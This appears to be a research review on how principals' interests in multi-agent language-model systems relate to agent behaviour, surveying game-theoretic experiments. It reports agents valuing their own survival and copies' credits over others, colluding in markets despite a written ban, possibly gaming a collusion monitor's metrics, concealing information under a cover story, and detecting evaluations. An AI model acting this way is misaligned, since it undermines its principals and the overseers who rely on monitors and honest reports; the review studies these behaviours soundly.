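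A debater rewarded for winning has an incentive to mislead the judge, even though a wrong verdict would hurt its owner. But Maria can change her debaters' rewards, as the retailer could change its agents' targets, whereas she can't change what her landlord wants.

### Competition as a design choice

Many other systems that surveys call competitive have only one principal. Tran and colleagues count LEGO as competitive, in which an Explainer agent suggests causes for an event and a Critic agent points out weaknesses so the Explainer can improve its answer. An editor and a writer work in much the same way, and few people would say their employer has conflicting interests.

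*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes SWE-Debate, a system that repairs software, as a non-cooperative game. Its agents start with different explanations of a fault and spend three rounds defending their own and criticising the others'. Another part of the system then weighs the evidence. The agents compete, but the developer wants the software repaired and doesn't care which explanation wins. Motger and colleagues warn that giving debaters fixed positions can impose conflict on a task that wouldn't naturally have any.

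The difficulty is clearest with "coopetition", which Tran and colleagues use for both negotiations and mixture-of-experts models. In the negotiations they cite, agents value the issues differently, so each can concede the ones that matter less to it. If the agents represented different people, those people would have mixed motives.

A mixture-of-experts model is a single AI model made up of specialised parts called experts. For each input, a gating mechanism selects the experts that contribute to the output. Tran and colleagues describe the experts as competing for selection while their combined work improves the result. But these experts aren't agents in the usual sense, because they don't plan or use tools, and their selection gains nothing for anyone. The developer wants a good model. The label "coopetition" therefore covers both a real conflict between people and a way of dividing up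 calculations.

Agents can also appear to cooperate when their principals' interests conflict. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) tested agents that act for different principals and keep their documents private in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* In one group of tests, agents exchange information to investigate a security incident, but one agent has a private memo with a cover story and instructions on what to conceal. Another agent holds the only evidence of what the first is hiding.

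The way agents treat one another can also change while their interests stay the same. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game of conquest in which each player has a secret objective and the first to achieve theirs wins. Players negotiate in private, but their promises aren't binding. Two players may help each other for a few turns and then turn against each other, even though neither player's objective has changed. A label based on a single conversation would therefore depend on which conversation the observer read.

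### Crossing architecture with interests

Yan and colleagues go further than most surveys by sorting 68 studies by both architecture and goal. A flat architecture is one in which peers communicate directly. A team consists of specialised groups, while a society is a larger population with shared norms, usually in a simulation. Their lists contain the following numbers of studies:

| Architecture | Cooperation | Competition | Mixed |
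|---|---|---|---|
| **Flat** | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| **Hierarchical** | 18 | 1 | 2 |
| **Team** | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| **Society** | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **Hybrid** | 10 | 2 | 5 |

Thirteen of the fifteen combinations of architecture and goal occur, so the architecture doesn't determine the goal, but the two are related. Of the 36 hierarchical and team systems, 31 are cooperative, compared with 18 of the other 32. One likely reason is that developers choose hierarchies and teams when they want to produce something, such as software, while researchers who simulate a society often want its members to have interests of their own. The table lists only representative studies, and its goals describe communication between agents, so it can't show how often principals' interests agree.

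Sorting real systems by their principals' interests gives a clearer test:

| Principals' interests | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|
| **One principal** | An enterprise's data agents working under a coordinator | Carlini's 16 agents building a C compiler |
| **Several principals, common interest** | A customer-service coordinator collecting records from other agents | Waymo's and Zoox's driverless cars avoiding a crash |
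| **Several principals, mixed motives** | Rival advertisers' agents bidding in an online auction | A buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiating a contract |
| **Several principals, opposed interests** | Two owners' programs playing poker through a central server | The same programs playing without a dealer |

The enterprise, customer-service and contract examples are tests by Shekkizhar and colleagues, not live deployments. The auction is a centralised marketplace with rival traders. Its program collects the bids and picks the winner, but each advertiser decides how much to bid. The advertisers compete for the same space, though they would all like lower prices. Qi and colleagues mention one agent built for such auctions, RTBAgent. Carlini's team is the reverse of the auction, with one owner and no coordinator.

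Poker is the example of opposed interests here, assuming each owner only wants to win as much money as possible. A server normally deals the cards in online games, but players can instead use a cryptographic method called mental poker to shuffle and deal encrypted cards by exchanging messages. This removes the central dealer without changing what the owners want.

A shared message pool can also serve either teammates or rivals. MetaGPT's agents use one to build a program together, while traders on a stock exchange post competing offers in an order book that everyone can read.

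"Centralised" can mean that messages pass through one point or that one agent gives the orders, and the difference affects how many principals a system can have. In the contract tests, a hub carries every message between the buyer's agent and the seller's but has no control over the deal, so the table lists the tests as decentralised. If the buyer's orchestrator could also command the seller's agent, the system would no longer be multi-principal as Qian and colleagues define it. Central command can therefore rule out independent principals, but it can't give the seller an interest in a lower price.

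### The shared-goal assumption in recent surveys

The older surveys made some room for conflict. In 2024, Guo and colleagues included a competitive category, although they also asked how systems fit "the collective objectives they are designed to achieve". Tran and colleagues made the shared goal more explicit in 2025. Work from 2026 varies too much to support a general claim that surveys assume a shared goal.

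Hao and colleagues, writing in January 2026, sort systems by payoffs into cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive, and expect most realistic settings to be mixed. They give the payoff of an agent with mixed motives as:

uᵢ = αᵢ × (private payoff) + (1 − αᵢ) × (shared payoff)

The number αᵢ, from 0 to 1, is the weight agent i gives to its private payoff. If αᵢ is 0 for every agent, they all have the same payoff, so their interests agree. Their interests can still agree if αᵢ is 1 for every agent. For example, two drivers who care only about their own safety both want to avoid a collision. Because αᵢ measures only how self-interested an agent is, we also need to compare the agents' private payoffs to find out whether their interests conflict.

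The same survey shows how hard it is to distinguish the agents' goals from their principals'. Hao and colleagues use FinCon, a financial system in which a manager agent coordinates the others, to illustrate a conflict between private profit and market stability, while Yan and colleagues list it under cooperation. Both descriptions could be right, since agents that work together for one investor may still harm everyone else in the market.

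Qi and colleagues (May 2026) also separate shared objectives from conflicting ones, and their examples of conflict include bargaining and auctions. The review of debate by Motger and colleagues (July 2026) does require a common task, but it covers a technique people mostly use to get better answers. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (July 2026) gives examples of how surveys organise the field, which include communication topology, memory, coordination protocol and the way systems evolve, but not interests.

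These few works can't establish how common the assumption is across the field, but they suggest that broad surveys now cover conflicting goals. Surveys still rarely specify whose goals these are. Hao et al. and Qi et al. classify systems by the agents' objectives or payoffs, so a debate run by one user and a dispute between two people can end up in the same class.

Shekkizhar and colleagues come closer to a classification by principals' interests. In their October 2026 study, they sort 488 scenarios, in which every agent has its own principal, into cooperative, mixed-motive and competitive. They set the pattern of connections separately, so an agent may see every other agent or only a central one. They argue that earlier studies of how agent systems fail assume a single orchestrator, a shared workspace or a single principal. Most of their own scenarios (374) are still cooperative.

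The paper uses "competitive" more loosely than game theory does. It applies the term to contract negotiations, which it scores partly on Pareto efficiency. That measure only makes sense if some deals are better than others for both sides, in which case the two sides have mixed motives.

Surveys can reasonably concentrate on architecture because many of the systems they cover come from one developer and serve one user at a time, so it is natural to take the goal as given and ask how to achieve it. Bădică and colleagues report a more critical version of this point from some researchers, who argue that many of these systems are really distributed applications because developers typically train language models to answer a user's requests, not to deal with other agents. If so, assuming a shared goal does little harm in a survey of such systems, as was the case when early researchers in distributed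 AI designed all the programs themselves.

A design that assumes agents' interests agree becomes risky when an engineer reuses it for agents with different owners. In more than 2,500 runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case where an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. They point out that a false claim from a teammate is usually a mistake, while one from the other side of a negotiation may be deliberate. An engineer who moves a coordinator from a coding team to a marketplace should therefore have it check reports it could previously trust.

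## Experiments on incentives and agent behaviour

The advice to check reports from other people's agents is based on the assumption that agents behave differently when their principals' interests conflict. Researchers have only begun to test this. Their experiments suggest that payoffs affect what language-model agents do, but that the choice of model and the wording of the prompt can affect it just as much.

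### What would count as evidence

Schelling's story of Holmes and Moriarty suggests a test in which changing only who wins the prize turns common interests into opposed ones. Two agents each choose one of two stations, and each can send the other a message first. The models, the links between them and the rest of the prompt stay the same. If agreement between interests affects behaviour, the agents should announce their stations honestly when their interests agree, and lie or ignore each other when they don't.

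A language model gets its payoffs from the prompt, so changing the payoffs means changing some of the text. The fairest comparison changes only the words or numbers that state the payoffs.

Experiments that keep the payoffs fixed and change something else, such as the story given to the agents, are also useful. If a new story changes the agents' choices as much as new payoffs do, knowing whether the principals' interests agree won't help much in predicting what the agents will do.

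Changing the units of the payoffs shouldn't affect anyone's choices. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested this with five commercial models, which played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma at ten payoff scales and in five languages. The models' cooperation rates changed with the scale, often in opposite directions, and the effect depended on the language. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more with a selfish persona than with a cooperative one.

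How a game is described also affects how much agents cooperate. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) combines published cooperation rates for three models in four mixed-motive games. By its conservative estimate, describing a game as sharing between friends instead of business raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points. The paper reconstructs these rates from earlier work, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

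### Copies, strangers and public choices

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) investigate why agents cooperate. Their work responds to incidents in which OpenAI models worked together during training, often in ways that reduced an individual agent's chance of completing its task. An agent might help a copy of itself because it cares about the copy, or only because the two share a goal. If their goals came into conflict, an agent that cared about its copy should keep helping, while one that helped only because of the shared goal should stop. Classifying systems by whether interests agree would therefore be a good guide to behaviour only if agents cooperate because of shared goals.

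Perrault and Wilder tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in a fictional workplace where models earn credits by completing tasks. Each model pays 10 credits a round for its computing and shuts down permanently if its balance falls below zero. The prompt says that credits are worth about $1 each and that the model may later be able to spend them on its own goals. The model then chooses between two packages of work and pay for itself and one other model, which has no say in the choice.

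| What is at stake | Package that favours the chooser | Package that favours the other model |
|---|---|---|
| **Credits** | A varying number of credits for the chooser | 40 credits for the other model |
| **The chooser's survival** | 1 credit for the chooser, which keeps it running | 10,000 credits for the other model |
| **The other model's survival** | 100 credits for the chooser | 1 credit for the other model, which keeps it running |
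| **Pleasant work** | All six of the chooser's tasks are of the kind it prefers | The chooser gives up one or two preferred tasks so that the other model gets two or four |

When its own survival is at stake, the chooser starts the round with 9 credits. If it earns one more, it has zero left after paying for its computing and keeps running. Otherwise its balance falls to −1. The last row applies to Sol and GLM. Fable preferred a varied set of tasks to any one kind, so it chose who got more variety.

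The researchers described the other model in seven ways. In two, it was the chooser's "continuation" or "fork", with the same weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) and the same history. In another two, it had the same weights but a different history, or differed in both. In the last three, it had different weights and either had similar goals, had similar capabilities, or had spent most of its spare credits on video games.

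The researchers also varied the consequences of the choice. In the baseline, the other model would never learn about it. In a public version, models that the chooser met later would see its choice. In an evaluation version, the prompt described a training exercise in which each model's score was its average number of credits over many runs.

All three models preferred more credits to fewer, so the payoffs mattered. But how much a model would give up depended on who would benefit. In the baseline, Sol valued credits for its continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals as highly as credits for itself, and valued credits for other models less. It often accepted its own shutdown so that its continuation could have 10,000 credits, but it almost never did this for any other model, including a fork.

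The descriptions of a continuation and a fork differed only in what they called the other model, so a difference in payoffs can't explain this result. Perrault and Wilder conclude that Sol places some value on the interests of an agent it regards as close to itself. However, they note that Sol also tended to let its continuation shut down when this earned Sol 100 credits, as if it were maximising the sum of the two balances. This could also mean that Sol treated itself and its continuation as a single party. In that case, a payoff table that listed them separately would make their interests look opposed even though Sol saw no conflict.

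When choices were public, Sol gave other models more credits and more of the tasks it preferred, as if to build a good reputation. It did not become more willing to shut down, which makes sense because a reputation is of no use to a model that has shut down. It also became no less willing to let other models shut down, which is harder to explain. GLM behaved much like Sol, although it showed some concern for the survival of every other model.

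Fable, by contrast, valued nearly every model's credits as highly as its own. It accepted its own shutdown for the other models' benefit and refused to let them be shut down for its benefit. The main exception was the model that played video games, which Fable was more willing to see shut down. Making its choices public had little effect.

The evaluation version gives copies a reason to cooperate. Suppose two copies of a model can each either take 20 credits or give the other 40. They will probably make the same choice, so each gets 40 if both give and 20 if both take. Fable, Sol and GLM all had the same information about the scoring rule. In this version, Fable valued its copies' credits more than other models' credits, while Sol and GLM became less generous overall, apparently because they focused on the credits they could get from the present choice.

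This is a good test of whether payoffs and identity matter, because Perrault and Wilder could change either one while keeping the model and most of the prompt fixed. It is a weaker test of the classification, because the chooser always picks between a package that is better for itself and one that is better for the other model. If each cares only about its own results, their interests are always opposed. Telling the chooser that the other model has similar goals comes closest to changing the class, since the chooser then benefits from what the other model does with its credits. Sol responded as the classification would predict, by valuing that model's credits more. But the same sentence may also have made the other model seem more like Sol, and Sol was just as generous with credits to a fork.

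The paper's text gives few sample sizes, and at least one result is based on only five usable answers. When Fable had to decide in public whether to shut down for the benefit of its continuation, it refused to answer 43 of 48 requests.

The models sometimes detected that the situation was artificial. In a sample of 400 responses from each model, 19 percent of GLM's baseline responses mentioned this, as did 46 percent of its responses in the evaluation version. The figures for Fable were 4 and 29 percent. Only four of Sol's responses mentioned it in total. These are minimum estimates of how often the models detected it, because most responses didn't mention an evaluation even when the prompt had announced one.

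The models' explanations only partly accounted for their behaviour. GLM's explanations usually mentioned reputation when public scrutiny made it more generous, but summaries of Sol's reasoning often didn't show what had changed its behaviour. Perrault and Wilder expect different framing to change the results in current models, and they present the experiment mainly as a method for studying future ones.

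### When a role conflicts with the payoffs

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) argues that a role in the prompt can make agents disregard their payoffs. Four copies of the same model played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each made one choice, such as whether a factory should pollute or whether to campaign against pollution.

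The researchers wrote 53 scenarios. In 41 "green" scenarios, it was an equilibrium for everyone to choose the environmentally friendly action, and in the other 12, called "tragedy" scenarios, for everyone to do the opposite. The agents either received personas describing their roles' motives or were told only to act strategically. They either saw the full payoff table or had to infer the incentives from a story. Each model played every scenario five times under each condition, or 205 green and 60 tragedy runs per condition.

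With personas, the four models almost never reached an equilibrium in the tragedy runs, even when they could see the payoffs. The next table shows how often they reached one without personas.

| | Green, payoffs hidden | Green, payoffs visible | Tragedy, payoffs hidden | Tragedy, payoffs visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-32B** | 96.1% | 16.6% | About 0% | 90% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 95.6% | 52.7% | About 0% | 65% |
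| **Mistral-7B** | 98.0% | 50.2% | 0% | 0% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 97.6% | 93.2% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers added or removed personas without changing the payoffs, so the experiment is good evidence that a role description can change the outcome. The wording of the persona also mattered. Seven versions in each scenario produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes, depending on the model.

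It is less clear that identity overrode incentives. An equilibrium required the right choice from all four agents, so one activist who insisted on campaigning could prevent the tragedy outcome. If each agent had independently followed its payoffs half the time, all four would have done so in only about 6 percent of runs. The near-zero rates therefore don't show that every agent ignored its payoffs.

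The personas also described what each role wanted, so an activist's persona and payoff table could conflict over the activist's interests. An agent that followed the persona may have been loyal to those interests as the persona described them. Agents without a persona were also told to act strategically, so their instructions differed in more than the missing persona.

Without personas and with visible payoffs, Qwen2.5-32B reached an equilibrium in 90 percent of tragedy runs but only 16.6 percent of green ones. If it had simply started to follow the payoffs, it should have reached one often in both, unless each agent expected the others to act badly. It may instead have taken "act strategically" to mean "act selfishly". Manoranjan and Gaikwad also acknowledge that a table with 16 combinations of actions may have been too much for the models, which are small and now fairly old.

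The green and tragedy scenarios differed in their stories as well as their payoffs, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of payoffs. One tragedy story described a trade embargo that made clean production impossible, while one green story described a carbon tax that made pollution unprofitable. To isolate that effect, the researchers would have had to change the payoffs while keeping the story the same.

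If the finding holds for newer models, the class of interests would still describe what the principals stand to gain or lose, but would predict their agents' behaviour poorly. Suppose a factory owner and a fishing village send agents to negotiate over a river, and the owner's agent has the persona of a responsible industrialist. It might agree to limits that the owner would reject. To predict this, the village would need to know about the persona as well as the owner's interests. In the delegation game, the persona would reduce the agent's individual alignment with its principal.

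### Teams with a common goal

Agents with a common goal have no reason to mislead one another, but they can still work together badly. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The two features were compatible, but they usually required changes to overlapping code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other. A pair succeeded only if their changes could be merged and both features then passed their tests.

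All five models did worse in pairs than when one agent built both features. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time in pairs, roughly half as often as they did alone. In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four.

Communication made little difference to success. The agents used up to 20 percent of their steps to send messages, which reduced clashing edits. Pairs that began with a plan had clashes in 29.4 percent of cases, compared with 51.5 percent for the others. But agreeing on who will edit which lines doesn't ensure that the agents' code will work together. In one case, two agents divided up the lines successfully but never discussed what values their code should use.

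Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand to find the causes. In 42 percent, an agent knew its partner's plan but acted as if the partner weren't carrying it out. In 32 percent, an agent broke a promise, and in the remaining 26 percent, the agents communicated badly, for example by leaving a question unanswered. A broken promise in a Prisoner's Dilemma might suggest that the agent had something to gain, but in CooperBench it could make both agents fail. A researcher who saw only the broken promises could easily mistake poor coordination for conflicting interests.

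CooperBench did not vary the payoffs, so it can't show how much a common goal helps. The same is true of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), in which Kim, Gu and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They tested 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark, and kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same. The tasks included web browsing, financial analysis and software engineering.

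The best arrangement depended on the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a centralised team scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, a team of independent agents scored 70 percent lower. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent if that agent already succeeded more than 45 percent of the time, because the overhead of coordination outweighed the small remaining gain.

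Part of the difference came from how errors spread. By the researchers' measure, independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a coordinator checked the work. A statistical model based on such features picked the best architecture for 87 percent of the combinations set aside for testing. Because the agents shared a goal throughout, an engineer could not have predicted the best architecture from the class of interests alone.

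A joint objective may not keep a team united. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues found in *COLOSSEUM* (2026) that some members can collude at the expense of that objective.

### A shared fishery

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a well-known test of language models with mixed motives. Its agents share a resource, such as a lake full of fish, for up to 12 rounds. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the basic rules. The lake holds up to 100 units of fish, and each agent decides privately how many to catch. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 units, but the stock collapses if it falls below 5.

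In a 2024 study, five agents fish from a shared lake. When the lake is full, each can catch 10 units every round without reducing the stock. If one takes 20 instead, it gains 10 immediately, but only 80 units will be available in the next round. All the agents want the lake to survive, but each would prefer that the others limit their catch. None of the 15 models tested had a survival rate above 54 percent.

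Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models in a harsher version. An agent needs 7 units per round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. In some runs, the agents could also propose laws, written as short computer programs, and vote on them. These laws could limit catches, share out resources or expel members. The table shows how often a community lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, based on 40 runs per condition. Expelled members do not count as starving.

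| Capacity of the lake | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays at 100** | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| **Falls to 65** | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| **Falls to 56** | 0% | 2.5% |

These figures aren't comparable with the 2024 result because of the added risk of starvation. Laws appeared to help when fish were plentiful, but the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

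Models given the same payoffs produced very different results. In the abundant lake without laws, every GPT-5.4 Mini agent survived in all five runs. Claude Haiku 4.5's agents overfished from the start and destroyed the stock in less than three rounds on average. Mistral Large 3's agents never overfished, but at least one of them starved in every run, although the lake could have fed them all.

Making fish scarcer changes the payoffs without changing the model, which is close to what the standard requires. But survival is a poor measure of behaviour here, because more agents would starve even if they behaved exactly as before. When the capacity falls to 56, the agents can catch only 28 units per round without depleting the lake, while five agents need 35.

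Rehm's treasury experiment is more informative. With the poorest lake, the community started with a common fund of 100 units instead of nothing, although the agents had to pass a law before they could use it. The fund could cover the shortage of 7 units per round for 14 rounds. The proportion of runs without starvation rose from 2.5 to 27.5 percent, and the agents almost stopped proposing to expel anyone. This is fairly good evidence that incentives affected their behaviour, since expulsion was no longer necessary for the rest to survive.

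However, letting the models reason for longer also raised the figure to 27.5 percent, without any change in the payoffs. In all 11 successful runs, the agents achieved this by removing members, whereas ten of the 11 successful communities with the treasury kept all five members.

Both self-interest and wording influenced how agents voted on expulsion. Agents sometimes wrote a general rule for removing members and learned whom it would remove only afterwards, before they voted. Seven of the eight models were less likely to vote for their own rule if it removed them. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85 percent of the time when they removed another member and 3 percent when they removed Qwen.

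In a separate test with 5,760 planned votes, Rehm kept the law the same but added short notes to the prompt, such as a reminder of the agent's duty to the community. A single sentence could raise support for the agent's own removal from 2.5 to 91 percent. The notes had the most effect when resources were scarce. Results for five of the prompts were within 9 percentage points of one another when resources were abundant, but spread over nearly 90 points when the lake couldn't feed everyone. A prompt that seems harmless when there is enough for everyone may therefore have a large effect once interests clash.

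The distribution of power can also affect the outcome. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents shared a renewable pool of money. Agents with equal power kept the pool near its maximum, but it collapsed earlier and more often as power became more unequal. All these games have mixed motives, so we could not predict from the class alone which communities are likely to fail.

### Firms that should compete

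Cooperation between agents is unwelcome when they run competing firms, as with the German petrol stations. In an experiment accompanying their argument for institutions, Pierucci and colleagues studied a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms with different costs could each make two products, and both could earn more if they divided the market by each concentrating on one product. The agents saw past quantities, prices and profits, but could not send each other messages.

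The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and paired each model with a copy of itself and with the other two. The six pairings played 15 times under each of three conditions. The first had no rules against collusion, the second had a written ban in the prompt, and in the third a program monitored the market and could issue warnings, fines and temporary suspensions. Collusion scores ran from 0 to 4, based on how far the firms had divided the market compared with the equilibrium for competing firms.

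| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average collusion score** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| **Average total profit** | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had little effect overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with the ban than without it. Penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of copies, so sharing weights seemed to matter less than it did for Sol.

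Pierucci and colleagues give a simple condition for a penalty to deter collusion:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, p is the probability that the institution detects and punishes it, and S is the cost of the punishment to the firm. If collusion earns a firm an extra $300 and the institution catches it half the time, the punishment must cost the firm at least $600. In the experiment, fines started at 35 percent of a firm's profit for the round and could rise to 100 percent.

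The market and models stayed the same, but the agents faced penalties and also received regular notices about their status, what they might lose and how to return to good standing. These notices may have helped them work out what the institution required. Repeating the experiment with the same notices but no fines would show how much of the improvement came from the incentives.

The monitoring program also used two of the measures that determined the collusion score: how much each firm specialised and how concentrated each market was. The agents could have learned to keep these measures low without competing harder in other ways. Profits fell, which is consistent with more competition, but the fines may also have reduced them.

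In this experiment, the incentive to collude outweighed a written ban, whereas in the environmental scenarios personas seemed to outweigh the payoffs. This may be because the firms saw their profits after each round and could adjust, while the agents in the environmental scenarios chose only once, without feedback. The experiments also used different models, so we can't tell whether the feedback or the choice of model explains the difference.

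### Payoffs in a prompt and people with something at stake

People in economic experiments usually play for real money. Perrault and Wilder point out that models can't receive such payments, and that it is unclear whether they would want them. Researchers therefore rely on models to act as though they value credits, fish or profits that exist only in the experiment. The results show how agents respond to described stakes. No principal loses a livelihood when the lake's fish stock collapses, and the models in the fictional workplace have no human principal.

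A real principal rarely gives an agent a payoff table. The agent has to work out what the principal wants and may then fail to act on it, as happened in the loyalty tests. So an agent that responds perfectly to payoffs in a prompt could still serve a real principal badly.

Of these experiments, only Anthropic's Project Deal had people trade their own belongings. Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes, and their agents then bargained without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time but carried out the trades from only one. Participants didn't learn which one was real until they had completed a survey. In the real version, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

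In two of the other versions, each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The participants wanted the same things in every version, so whether their interests agreed can't explain the difference in price.

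Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its chance of making a sale or on the price, once the researchers controlled for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. But people chose their own agents' instructions, so those who wanted an aggressive agent may have differed from the others in ways that also affected the result.

The agents also made mistakes about what people wanted. One bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. No one would have predicted this from the buyer's or the seller's interests.

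Project Deal tested the effect of a better agent but didn't vary the principals' interests. Buyers and sellers had mixed motives throughout, since both could gain from a sale but wanted different prices. An experiment could test the classification by randomly assigning pairs of participants to one of two payment rules. In some pairs, each person would keep their own gain, while in others the two would split the combined gain equally. With an equal split, the price wouldn't matter, and both people would want a sale whenever the buyer valued the item more than the seller did.

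Researchers could keep the models, interviews and market the same under both rules and test whether agents revealed their principals' price limits more freely when doing so cost the principals nothing. They could tell some agents about the payment rule and let others learn about it from their principals. If only the agents that had been told changed their behaviour, the experiment would show that agents could respond to payoffs stated in a prompt, but not that they could discover their principals' interests themselves.
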